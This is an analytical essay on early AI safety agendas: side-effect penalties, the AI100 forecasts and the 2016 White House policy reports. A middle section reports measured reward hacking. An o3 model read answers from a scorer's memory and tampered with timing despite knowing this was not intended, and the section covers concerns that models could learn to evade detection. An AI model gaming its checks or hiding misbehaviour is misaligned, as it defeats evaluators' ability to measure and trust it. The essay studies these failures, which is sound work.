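Here *d* measures the distance between states, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose *d* counts the objects that differ from how they were at the start. Moving a box earns 10 points, but the direct route knocks over a vase, and a detour loses 1 point for the extra time. Without a penalty, the direct route scores 10 and the detour scores 9, so the robot breaks the vase. If *λ* is 2, the direct route changes two objects and scores 10 − 4 = 6. The detour changes only the box and scores 9 − 2 = 7, so the robot goes around. A weight above 9 is too high, because both routes then score below zero and the robot does best by leaving the box where it is.

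Now suppose an office worker puts a mug on a desk. The distance from the starting state rises by one, and the robot loses 2 points for something it did not do. If it can remove the mug by giving up fewer than 2 points, it will. The penalty gives it a reason to undo or prevent any change, including changes that happen naturally or that other people make.

The repair is to compare the world with what would have happened anyway. Let *s*′ₜ be the state that the office would have reached by the same moment if the robot had followed a passive policy, for example by standing still:

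score = task reward − *λ* × *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*′ₜ)

The mug is on the desk in both cases, so the robot is no longer penalized for it, but would now be penalized for removing it. The vase breaks only if the robot acts, so the penalty for breaking it remains.

This version still has problems. One is that doing nothing can have effects of its own. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested starting from a policy that engineers know to be safe, even if it performs poorly, and improving on it. But somebody has to find such a policy for each kind of task.

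The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is constant if the description records only that it is switched on, but always changing if the description records the angle of its blades. The count in the example above has a similar weakness, since it treats a broken vase and a moved chair as equally bad.

A penalty on change also discourages welcome side effects. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that designers really want to avoid harming other people's interests. That would require a system with a good model of those interests, which the paper considered a long way off.

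"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising an agent's influence, so that a robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure, called empowerment, tracks how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. A naive penalty could even lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

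None of these methods was ready for use, but researchers could test them immediately. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a simple simulation in which an agent has to move a block past vases, with a new random layout each time. If the agent learned to avoid the vases without anyone telling it to, researchers could try more realistic settings.

### Three trends instead of a date

Amodei and colleagues gave three reasons to expect these problems to matter more. Researchers were increasingly using reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions affect what it sees and learns next. Agents and their environments were becoming more complex, which leaves more things to damage and more ways to game a reward. Systems were also gaining autonomy, and a machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people are not in a position to correct, unlike software that only makes recommendations,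 which can usually do limited harm.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that some of the problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could fix them before they did much damage. If an advertising system had a faulty feedback loop, for instance, its owner would lose some revenue until somebody replaced it. The paper predicted that the problems would become "increasingly important" as AI advanced, but did not say how quickly.

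This argument was easier for sceptics to accept than the home-insurance argument of 2015, because they only had to notice what laboratories were already doing and did not have to grant even a small chance of very capable AI. However, a forecast that gives the direction of change but not how fast it will happen is hard to prove wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also assumes that its research will carry over to later systems, calling it "likely to be robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. But the solutions may not carry over even if the problems do. If later systems work on different principles, a penalty that keeps a simulated agent from breaking vases may be of little help, even though side effects are still a concern.

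### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Nine years later, researchers could check the forecast against measurements of reward hacking in widely used models. The non-profit evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's model o3 had hacked in 0.7% of runs across one large set of software tasks, and in every run of one AI research task. In one example, METR asked o3 to write a fast program. The model wrote code that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing. This resembles the cleaning robot that disables its own vision.

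"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mostly explained reward hacking by the difficulty of writing down what a designer wants. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, so a lack of understanding did not fully explain its behavior.

Clearer instructions did not solve the problem either. On another task, o3 hacked in 80% of runs under the original prompt, according to METR's figures, reprinted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. METR ran each prompt just 20 times, so the differences between them mean little, but none of the prompts came close to stopping the behaviour.

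*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) bears directly on the first of the three trends. It compared four models before and after further training that included reinforcement learning. In one of its eight settings, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. The further-trained version exploited such flaws more often in all four cases, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier versions struggled to make enough progress to cheat in the harder settings. That would fit the 2016 paper's suggestion that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously.

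By June 2026, cheating could make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

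Reward hacking has therefore become more important, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted in 2016, but it has not become steadily more common. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Such large differences among models from the same year suggest that a developer's training methods greatly affect how often its models cheat.

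A low rate can also mislead. METR had warned in its review of Sol that if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had raised a similar difficulty in 2016, when it proposed leaving deliberate weaknesses in a system as trip wires to reveal an agent willing to exploit them. It noted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

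### What the authors set aside

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they left these subjects out of their main discussion. Near the end, they listed them briefly with a question for each, and added abuse (using AI to attack people) and transparency (understanding what a complicated system is doing). They said that research on these topics had "both urgency and great promise" and overlapped with their own.

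Fairness problems overlap considerably with accidents. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's hypothetical example, a bank's algorithm turned down more black applicants. If the bank did not want that result, the harm was unintended and came from poor design, so it counts as an accident under the paper's definition. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left fairness out to limit its scope, but its definition of an accident gives no reason to treat fairness separately.

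"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also described several communities that already worked on safety. One studied systems that interact with the physical world, and had formally verified the collision avoidance system for aircraft in the United States. Such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. Another was the "futurist community", which included Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The authors credited it with raising concern about the "long term implications" of AI, but thought it had paid little attention to modern machine learning. In this passage, they treated long-term concerns mainly as other people's work, although they hoped their own research would help with them.

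### What the authors gained and gave up

The most immediate benefit of sorting by cause was that researchers had experiments to run. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI called the problems "very practical" and reported that some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning.

The paper also helped to make safety a respectable topic in machine learning. It came from researchers at leading laboratories and universities, who described accidents in terms their colleagues already used. The White House drew on it in a report in October 2016. Three years later, a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, aimed to bring short-term and long-term safety researchers together. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, explained that the organisers had sorted the subject into specification, robustness and assurance,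 each of which covered both time horizons. They placed fairness under specification, with reward hacking and side effects. Victoria Krakovna had commented on the 2016 paper, so the resemblance between the two schemes is probably not a coincidence.

Sorting risks by cause does little to help set priorities. The same kind of mistake can break a vase or overload a power grid, but a funder or a government would want to know which disasters are likely, how bad they would be and how soon they might happen. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and described the risk of larger ones as harder to gauge. It did not try to estimate either risk.

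"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gave less attention to part of the long-term agenda. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had treated systems that resist being switched off as a central part of the control problem. Amodei and colleagues mentioned shutdown only briefly, in their discussion of side effects, and called it an interesting problem in its own right. Their research programme might indirectly help readers who feared loss of control, but they wrote little about that outcome.

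### Raji and Dobbe's critique

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, of the AI Now Institute at New York University, objected from the other direction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a paper they wrote for a 2020 ICLR workshop and posted online in 2023. They compared three of the five problems with real failures and concluded that a focus on the designer's intentions neglects the organisations that run AI systems and the people those systems affect.

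Two fatal car crashes offer a test of the idea of safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed outside a crosswalk, which looks like a technical fault. The test driver had also been looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked the recordings they had of their drivers. American crash investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but relied too heavily on its Autopilot system. In both cases, people failed to use a safety mechanism that depended on them.

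Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was a contest in which Netflix released viewing records so that outsiders could improve its recommendations. A subscriber sued over the loss of privacy, a risk that customers bore while the company benefited from better recommendations. Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without the threat of legal action. They also pointed to harm that happens before anyone uses a system, such as poor pay for the workers who label training data.

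Raji and Dobbe illustrated the problem of scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and Watson's advice was often too general to help. When a promising drug was approved on the basis of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for that disease, but Watson's recommendations did not change. Raji and Dobbe suggested that some tasks may be unsuitable for machine learning. Readers can easily overlook the option of not using it when every problem on a list comes with proposals for better algorithms.

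The Uber case is strong evidence that technical fixes are not enough, but it does not show that they are unimportant. A car that recognised the pedestrian might have stopped, and so might one with an attentive driver. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to fit the three problems, so the cases cannot show how often institutions are the main cause of failure.

The Netflix case raises a different difficulty because the company released the records on purpose, so the harm may not count as an accident. In its defense, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" openly set privacy aside and called for more work on it. It also said that methods for limiting side effects could not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system. But it noted that people often called the prevention of accidents "AI safety". If that name covers only accidents, harm that a company foresees and accepts falls outside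 safety, however serious it is.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), co-written by Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the six authors from 2016, partly answered the objection. Its section on "Systemic Safety" covers hazards that arise when people deploy AI, which widened the technical agenda beyond the design of a single system. But Raji and Dobbe had also wanted the people whom a system affects to have a say in its safety requirements and a meaningful way to object.

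## Why did the first AI100 report stop at 2030?

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers roughly the next 15 years because the committee that commissioned it wanted a picture of everyday life in a typical North American city in 2030. A panel convened by Stanford University published the report three months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had sorted accidents without using dates. The 2030 end date let the panel make forecasts that later readers could check, and reasonably report that it saw no imminent threat to humanity. But the panel also said that superhuman robots were probably impossible, which no study of the years to 2030 could establish.

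### A study planned for a hundred years

AI100 is short for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Horvitz proposed it to Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted that June. He had commissioned the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and thought many of its questions were too large for a single study. A standing committee therefore recruits a new panel every five years. Each panel spends about a year assessing how AI has advanced and how it affects people, then publishes a report. According to Horvitz's slides from December 2016, the endowment will fund the study for as long as Stanford exists.

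The founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), suggests 18 topics for the panels. Most are about systems in use or expected soon, but one is loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz asked whether people could one day lose control of superintelligent machines, how that might happen, and what research would help address "the rise of a dangerous superintelligence".

He did not assume that any of this could happen, but he thought people's anxieties needed an answer even if they were unwarranted. He thought a study could provide one by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by recommending work that would make them less likely. Under a separate topic, communication with the public, he raised the opposite worry, that premature fear of losing control might slow or stop valuable AI research.

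### Eighteen topics and eight domains

In the summer of 2015 the standing committee, chaired by the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz, wrote instructions for the first panel and recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to lead it. The panel's 17 members came from universities and companies, and included specialists in law, political science and economics as well as AI.

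AI100's committee considered a survey of AI's subfields, a study of one technology such as machine learning, and a study of particular applications. It settled on "AI and Life in 2030" because uses of AI would affect one another and interact with other changes in society. It chose cities because most people live in them, then narrowed the focus to a typical North American city because cities vary so much around the world and the first panel's capacity was limited.

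The report's preface explains the choice of theme and place but gives no reason for choosing 2030. The year does fit the report's structure, since each chapter reviews about 15 years of progress and then anticipates the next 15. Fifteen years also spans three of the study's five-year cycles, so later panels could check the forecasts before 2030. When the report came out, 14 of the 15 years were left.

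The panel divided the report into eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. Some of Horvitz's topics fit these domains much better than others.

| Topic in the 2014 memo | Treatment in the 2016 report |
|---|---|
| Delays in putting AI to use | Advice to remove obstacles and share more data in healthcare |
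| Economics | A domain of its own, with a call for debate on sharing the gains |
| Privacy | Warnings about surveillance, and a call for more research |
| Collaboration between people and machines | A research priority, and a challenge in healthcare and education |
| Warfare | Outside the report's scope |
| Loss of control | A brief reassurance |

The first AI100 report leaves out warfare because, according to its preface, military uses did not fit a study of North American cities. The preface adds that these uses still need careful monitoring. It has no similar note about loss of control.

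The 2030 end date was not a good enough reason to leave out the question of how to control much more capable AI. In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had argued that research on this question should begin immediately. The panel could have asked what researchers needed to do about it by 2030 without predicting that such AI would exist by then.

AI100's panel looked further ahead on the economy. It wrote that in the longer term AI might become a radically different way of creating wealth, that everyone should be entitled to a share, and that it was "not too soon" to debate how to divide the gains. By "longer term" the panel meant a later, unspecified date. The 2015 agenda had placed jobs and income in its short-term part and resistance to shutdown in its long-term part, so the two documents took a long view of nearly opposite subjects.

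### Advice for governments

The panel's main recommendations were that governments at every level acquire technical expertise in AI and remove impediments to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems, and that public and private funders spend more on that research.

The panel was wary of regulation and warned that badly informed rules could stifle innovation or drive it elsewhere. At least 16 US agencies already governed parts of the economy that involved AI. The panel's model was privacy law that combines broad legal duties with transparency and real enforcement. It thought this approach encouraged companies to develop better practices than strict controls did.

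Horvitz justifies this advice in his slides by arguing that regulating "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ by domain. For example, a transport agency understands crashes, and a medical regulator understands faulty devices.

Dividing AI by domain, as the report did, makes sense while each system does one job, and in 2016 each one did. The panel saw no sign of a "general purpose" AI and observed that every application took years of specialised research. The division makes less sense when a single system can write software, answer medical questions and help somebody plan a fraud, because separate rules for each industry may leave nobody in charge of the system itself.

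### What a forecast to 2030 can support

In the executive summary, the panel found no cause for concern that AI is an "imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intent of their own, or was likely to in the near future. The panel went further in the overview, where it called frightening portrayals of AI fictional and said that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible".

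These claims need different evidence. AI researchers are fairly well placed to judge what laboratories are close to building. But a claim that something is probably impossible also covers every later date, and knowing the state of the field in 2016 is much less help in judging it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman machines have a 3% chance of arriving by 2030, a 60% chance between 2030 and 2100, and a 37% chance of arriving later or never. The forecaster can agree that they aren't imminent but has to reject "probably impossible", because the forecast implies at least a 63% chance that they eventually arrive. David Chalmers held a similar view in 2010.

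The overview offers no argument for the stronger claim, and the AI100 panel's own account of intelligence suggests the opposite. The panel placed calculators and human brains on a single spectrum, differing in scale, speed, autonomy and generality but not in kind. On that view, it is hard to see what would stop machines from eventually passing the human level.

A more charitable reading is that the panel meant to dismiss only the "race" of robots seen in films, since the sentence begins by contrasting reality with the movies. The dismissal would not apply to a superintelligent program running in a data centre. But then the sentence does not address the loss of control that Horvitz had asked about, although many readers would have assumed that it did.

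The panel also used a narrow test for danger. It looked for machines with intentions of their own, and thought it unlikely that short-term systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm". But a system can be dangerous without choosing to harm anyone, as with the accidents described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro expected.

Horvitz was more careful when he presented the findings that December. On a slide about fears of a "Rise of the Machines", he quoted the two sentences from the executive summary but left out the claim about impossibility. On another slide, he listed "differences" over superintelligence among the findings of the AAAI panel. If experts disagreed about the danger in 2009, a later panel needed to give an argument before calling superhuman machines probably impossible. Horvitz's memo had suggested calming people by *showing*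 that the feared outcomes were infeasible, but the overview only asserts that they were.

### A calming message

The panel wrote for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers, and it had a reason to reassure them. It expected fear and suspicion to cause mistakes that would slow AI down or drive it underground, which would also hold back work on making AI safe. The argument has some force, since researchers who work in secret are harder to check. But it gives a panel a motive to play down dangers as well as to correct exaggerations.

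Reporters immediately repeated the reassurance. In *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*, Digital Trends told readers they could forget about robot attacks, "at least anytime soon". GeekWire advised readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least the next 15 years. Both outlets put a time limit on the reassurance, and the Digital Trends article did not repeat the claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

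GeekWire's version is still stronger than the executive summary's, because a threat that was not imminent in 2016 could arrive in 2028. But the panel encouraged this reading by immediately describing the useful applications it expected between 2016 and 2030.

The White House also cited the report within weeks. Officials could work with a document about buses, hospitals and schools more easily than with a discussion of superintelligence. The message was optimistic but not entirely complacent, since Stone acknowledged in the Digital Trends article that people can use any technology "in evil ways".

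Stopping at 2030 also let readers check whether the panel was right. The panel predicted, for instance, that robots would deliver supplies around hospitals, but that for at least 15 years people would still have to put the supplies in place in each room. That prediction is far easier to test than the 2015 agenda's claim that there was a "non-negligible probability" of very capable AI at some unspecified time.

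### The reports of 2021 and 2026

The standing committee had hoped that the first report would be useful for its failures as well as its successes. AI100 later made these easier to see by publishing *2016 Overview (Annotated)*, which adds notes from 2021 to the original text. Readers can switch off the notes, and the original wording remains, including "or probably even possible". Keeping it is good practice, because quietly revising old predictions makes it harder to learn from them.

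The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in 2021. GeekWire summarised its message as saying that the field had reached a turning point, and that people had to pay attention to AI's everyday uses and to how others were abusing it. The second panel also changed the format by answering a set of questions that later panels could ask again every five years, so the study no longer needed a target year to make its reports comparable.

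The third report appeared on 10 November 2026, from a panel of 12 led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. The summary in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists 12 conclusions, several of them on subjects that the first report had left out or dismissed. The 2016 report had excluded military AI because it focused on a North American city, but the third panel concluded that military AI had become "a transformative force in active conflicts". The panel also concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were emerging, and that existing ethical concerns needed more attention than ever.

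That is a striking change from the 2016 overview, in which the first panel called the frightening portrayals of AI fictional. The conclusion withdraws that blanket reassurance, but it does not specify which risks have emerged, so it is not a finding that people are about to lose control of AI.

The third panel was also much less confident about forecasting. "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," its members wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). They noted that even five years earlier, few people had predicted the state of AI in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced a talk that month in which Wooldridge planned to revisit the second panel's predictions and ask why the field's insiders had underestimated the gains from scaling, which means building systems with more computing power and data. If experts can miss this much in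 five years, limiting their forecasts to 14 years does not make them reliable.

### The forecasts in late 2026

With four years left, some of the first panel's forecasts can already be compared with events.

The panel expected autonomous transportation to be commonplace "soon". It thought that by 2030 people in cities would own fewer cars, and that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes autonomous vehicles as deployed at mass scale, with promising early safety records.

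The panel was right about the direction but probably too optimistic about how quickly cities would change, since four years is little time to get rid of traffic jams and parking problems.

The panel expected robots to deliver packages and clean offices, but thought that technical limits and the cost of reliable machinery would confine them to narrowly defined commercial uses for the foreseeable future. This forecast has held up fairly well. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that robots still struggled in unstructured environments, though autonomous vehicles were a notable exception.

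In 2016, the panel accurately described AI as a collection of specialised tools, each the product of years of separate work. It based most of what it expected by 2030 on this description, and the executive summary anticipates growth in "similarly targeted applications". According to Constantin, Wooldridge said in November 2026 that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021, with millions of users. The first panel therefore did not anticipate the largest change in AI during the period.

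The reassurance about humanity is harder to judge. In September 2026, leading AI executives, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a grave threat from AI and called for slower development, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Their warnings do not prove that a disaster will happen before 2030 or that the panel was wrong about 2016. But they came from people building the most capable systems, only ten years into the 15 years of calm that GeekWire had offered its readers.

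The panel probably expected too much of cars, which it could picture clearly, and it expected too little of software that did not yet exist. It missed the arrival of general-purpose AI within ten years, so it had little basis for judging what machines could *never* do. Its remark about superhuman robots therefore deserves much less weight than its forecasts about transport and healthcare.

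## Why did the White House say long-term concerns should barely affect policy?

In October 2016, the Obama White House argued that fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those fears were justified. This was a good argument about research funding, because people who disagreed about superintelligence often wanted the same research. It was weaker for regulation, because someone who expected superintelligence to be dangerous could reasonably want rules that a sceptic would reject.

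### Three reports, five workshops and 161 responses

The White House published three reports on AI in the last months of 2016. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. It surveys AI's uses and risks and makes 23 recommendations, mostly to federal agencies.

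A companion document from the same Council, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), sets priorities for government-funded research. It received less press, as the Computing Community Consortium (2016), a body for American computing researchers, noted that month. The third report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December.

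Officials prepared for the first report by holding five public workshops with universities and other groups. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | Social good |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control |
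| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects |

The Strategic Plan mentions only four workshops, the number the White House had announced in May. The New York workshop was part of the AI Now symposium, which focused on the near term.

The White House also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected extracts about safety and long-term outcomes in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI chose the extracts, so they are not a representative sample, but they show that respondents disagreed widely about superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that people who feared rogue AI wrongly imagined that machines could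 become conscious. But Manuel Beltran of Boeing expected general AI to have "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

The respondents agreed much more about research. Stephen Smith, who wrote for AAAI, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but he called research on safer AI urgent and wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which took superintelligence very seriously, proposed four topics researchers could start on immediately. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appear in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The others were interruptibility, which means ensuring that a system has no incentive to resist when people stop it, and value learning, which means inferring what users want even when they behave irrationally.

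A company selling household robots could use progress on any of the four. The responses therefore gave officials some reason to think that worried and sceptical experts wanted similar things.

### The argument in three steps

In a short passage near the start of its first report, the Council set out its position on superintelligence. The argument has three steps:

1. General AI will not arrive for at least decades.
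2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
3. These fears should therefore have little impact on current policy.

The Council took the fears seriously enough to explain how an intelligence explosion might happen and to write that, in the worst case, people could go extinct. In a footnote, it added that it was "far from certain" that an explosion was likely or even possible, and that machine intelligence might keep growing gradually after it passed the human level.

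For the second step, the Council argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with less extreme risks that already existed in security, privacy and safety. It also said the government should invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they bring. The argument about preparation has some merit, because an agency that learns to check the software in a driverless car gains staff, test methods and experience that it will need if it ever has to check a more capable system.

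If the best policy really is the same whether general AI is five or 50 years away, the second step supports the conclusion without the first. But the first step makes the second more believable, because rules for containing a superintelligence can wait only if nobody will build one for decades. An error in the forecast would therefore weaken the whole argument.

The Council's own proposals also fit the second step imperfectly. Officials who were certain that the fears were baseless would have little reason to fund research on managing superintelligence; they would fund it only because they were unsure. This is the home-insurance argument of the 2015 research agenda, that an uncertain loss can justify a modest payment. It is easier to defend than the claim that policy would be the same either way, because under it, the chance of disaster affects what a government should do.

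### When the same policy is best in both cases

The table shows what the second step requires, using invented numbers for the net benefit to society. The first row is roughly the Council's policy. The other two rows add compulsory inspections of advanced AI projects. The burden of these inspections subtracts 4 points.

| Policy | Fears not justified | Fears justified |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with present risks and fund research | 10 | −50 |
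| Add inspections that do not work | 6 | −54 |
| Add inspections that work | 6 | −20 |

If inspections do not work, the first policy is best in both columns, and officials can choose it without deciding whether the fears are justified. This may have been the case in 2016, when there was no general AI to inspect and nobody quite knew what an inspector should look for.

If inspections work, the first policy is best only when the fears are not justified, so officials have to consider how likely the danger is. Let *p* be the chance that the fears are justified. The first policy is worth 10 − 60*p* on average, and the policy with working inspections is worth 6 − 26*p*. Inspections become the better choice once *p* is above 4/34, or about 12%. At 5%, the first policy is worth 7 points and the policy with inspections 4.7. At 20%, they are worth −2 and 0.8.

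The argument therefore holds only if the same available policy is best in both cases. The Council asserted that this was almost true but did not compare its policy with any stricter one. Even if it is almost true, the few policies that differ could be the ones that prevent a disaster.

Bill Hibbard, who wrote the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, proposed a policy that does differ. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to comparing AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing, although he acknowledged that the Council was only reporting what others had said. He thought the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He expected that AI would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, and that the most intelligent machines would use languages people could not understand.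 He suspected that officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public.

The Council wanted agencies to ensure that AI systems bought with certain federal grants were transparent enough when they helped make important decisions about people. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and inner workings of all advanced AI systems, including those that companies keep as trade secrets. He accepted that publishing this could help criminals build harmful AI, so he also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful systems around the world, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

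Hibbard identified a policy, a global detection programme, that makes much more sense if the long-term concerns are justified. A government that expected AI to be about as important as smartphones would have little reason to inspect every powerful system in the world. The programme would have been hard to design in 2016, however, and some of Hibbard's predictions are very confident.

### The 20-year forecast

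A defender of the Council could reply that stricter policies can wait until general AI is closer. Whether that is safe depends on how far away general AI is and how much warning people will get.

According to the letter at the front of the October report, machines are "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. In the main text, the Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. However, the expert estimates in the footnote to that sentence range from 2030 to centuries in the future. The earliest date was only 14 years away, so the experts agreed less than the Council suggested.

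A later chapter cites a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Half of the respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance of general AI by 2040, and 80% thought it would arrive eventually. Most expected it to surpass human intelligence at some point.

These figures are hard to reconcile with "very unlikely". Suppose a respondent gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and also accepts the Council's forecast, which runs to October 2036. If "very unlikely" means 10%, the respondent must give general AI a 40% chance of arriving in the roughly four years that remain. This is possible to believe, but strange without a reason to expect a breakthrough in the late 2030s.

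The Council could reasonably disagree with the survey, whose predictions it called highly uncertain. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Researchers had also told officials that they saw no clear path to general AI. But the Council cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That is as much a reason to doubt the Council's own 20-year forecast as it is to doubt the survey.

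John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the October letter. They and others also signed a similar letter for the December report, in which "very unlikely" had become "unlikely". A policymaker who reads "very unlikely" as 5% and "unlikely" as 25% would draw quite different conclusions from the table above.

### Watching for milestones

If long-range forecasts are so poor, it makes sense to watch for signs that general AI is approaching, and the Council devoted three of its 23 recommendations to this. It asked its AI subcommittee to monitor progress and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones. It wanted the government to watch for the same milestones in other countries, and it asked companies to tell the government if they expected to reach one soon.

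Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone. Some looked for systems that could handle broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. Others looked for a single method that could replace several specialised ones. A third group looked for progress on specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another much faster. The Council's example was a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

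Ten years later, progress on these milestones has been uneven, and an official who tracked only robotics would have missed most of it. A single language model can now translate between many languages and write poetry in Russian. But robots still struggled in unstructured environments in 2026, according to Stanford's AI Index, so the housecleaning milestone looks further off.

Barack Obama also hoped that people would see general AI coming. He discussed AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, in an interview that *Wired* published on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. The letter at the front of the Council's report has the same date. In remarks quoted by MIRI, Obama called general AI "a reasonably long way away" and said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI was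 approaching. If it came in three or five decades, he expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it coming and work out what to do.

This plan relies on a long interval between the warning and the danger. If machine intelligence grows gradually, as the Council thought it might, there could be years to respond. In an intelligence explosion, the scenario that frightened people most, the interval could be very short, so monitoring would be least useful there. The current generation may also have to face the problem, rather than a later one, since leading AI executives were already warning of a grave threat in September 2026.

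The monitoring plan also depended on voluntary disclosure. The Council recognised that competition could make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow, but it only recommended that industry "work with government". It also did not specify what the government should do when AI reached a milestone, although monitoring is more useful with a planned response.

### Cleaning robots and biased software

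The Council paid far more attention to accidents with existing systems. Several speakers at the workshops had mentioned "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which was published only a few days before Dario Amodei, its first author, spoke in Pittsburgh on 28 June. The Council quoted the paper's full list of five accident problems, along with the cleaning-robot examples.

The Council thought these examples showed that an AI system's intelligence can be "deep but narrow". A robot might be superhuman at finding dirt and still not know to keep a wet mop away from electricity. The Council described the overall problem as how to give machines common sense.

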